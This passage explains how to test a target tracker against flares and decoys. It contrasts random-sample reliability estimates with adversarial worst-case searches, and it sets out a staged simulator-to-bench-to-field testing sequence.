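Suppose a tracker fails whenever a flare appears within a narrow range of angles, and this range makes up 1% of the simulated conditions. Its success rate in random testing is 99%. A series of 59 random runs would miss the weakness 55% of the time, and the tester would correctly report at least 95% reliability. But an opponent who discovered the range and always released flares within it would defeat the tracker every time. If the sample left out a type of decoy altogether, no number of runs would show how the tracker handles it. The 119 independent frames have the same limitation, because their number determines how precisely testers can estimate average performance,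 while an opponent would look for the conditions in which the tracker fails.

A worst-case search looks for such weaknesses directly. The program starts with random conditions, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, changes them slightly and runs the simulation again. It needs a graded measure, such as the gap between the target's score and that of the best false candidate, because a record of hits and misses does not show how close each run came to a failure.

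Earlier results show that a system can perform much worse against optimized interference than against random or unoptimized interference. In CounterSim, optimizing the decoys more than halved the effectiveness of Gray and colleagues' tracker. In the robot arm experiments, some tasks still succeeded under random spots of light, but none did when the spots were chosen to cause failure.

A search may find failures that depend on an error in the simulator, such as a flare brighter than any real one or a laser spot with an impossible shape. The tester therefore has to restrict the search to physically possible conditions and repeat the worst cases with real hardware. The failure rate during a search isn't an estimate of the failure rate in service, because the search is designed to find failures. A search that finds nothing may have been too short or started in the wrong place, so a report should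 state how many conditions the search tried.

Because the test methods differ in cost, they are probably best used in sequence. A simulator can run many thousands of conditions, some chosen at random and others by a search. The worst few dozen can then be tested on a bench or with a scene projector, and the handful that still cause break-lock are the best candidates for an outdoor trial, if safety rules permit. The success rate comes from a separate set of random runs. After the designers correct a weakness, testers need new random conditions and a new search, because a recognizer that passes the old tests may only have learned those cases.
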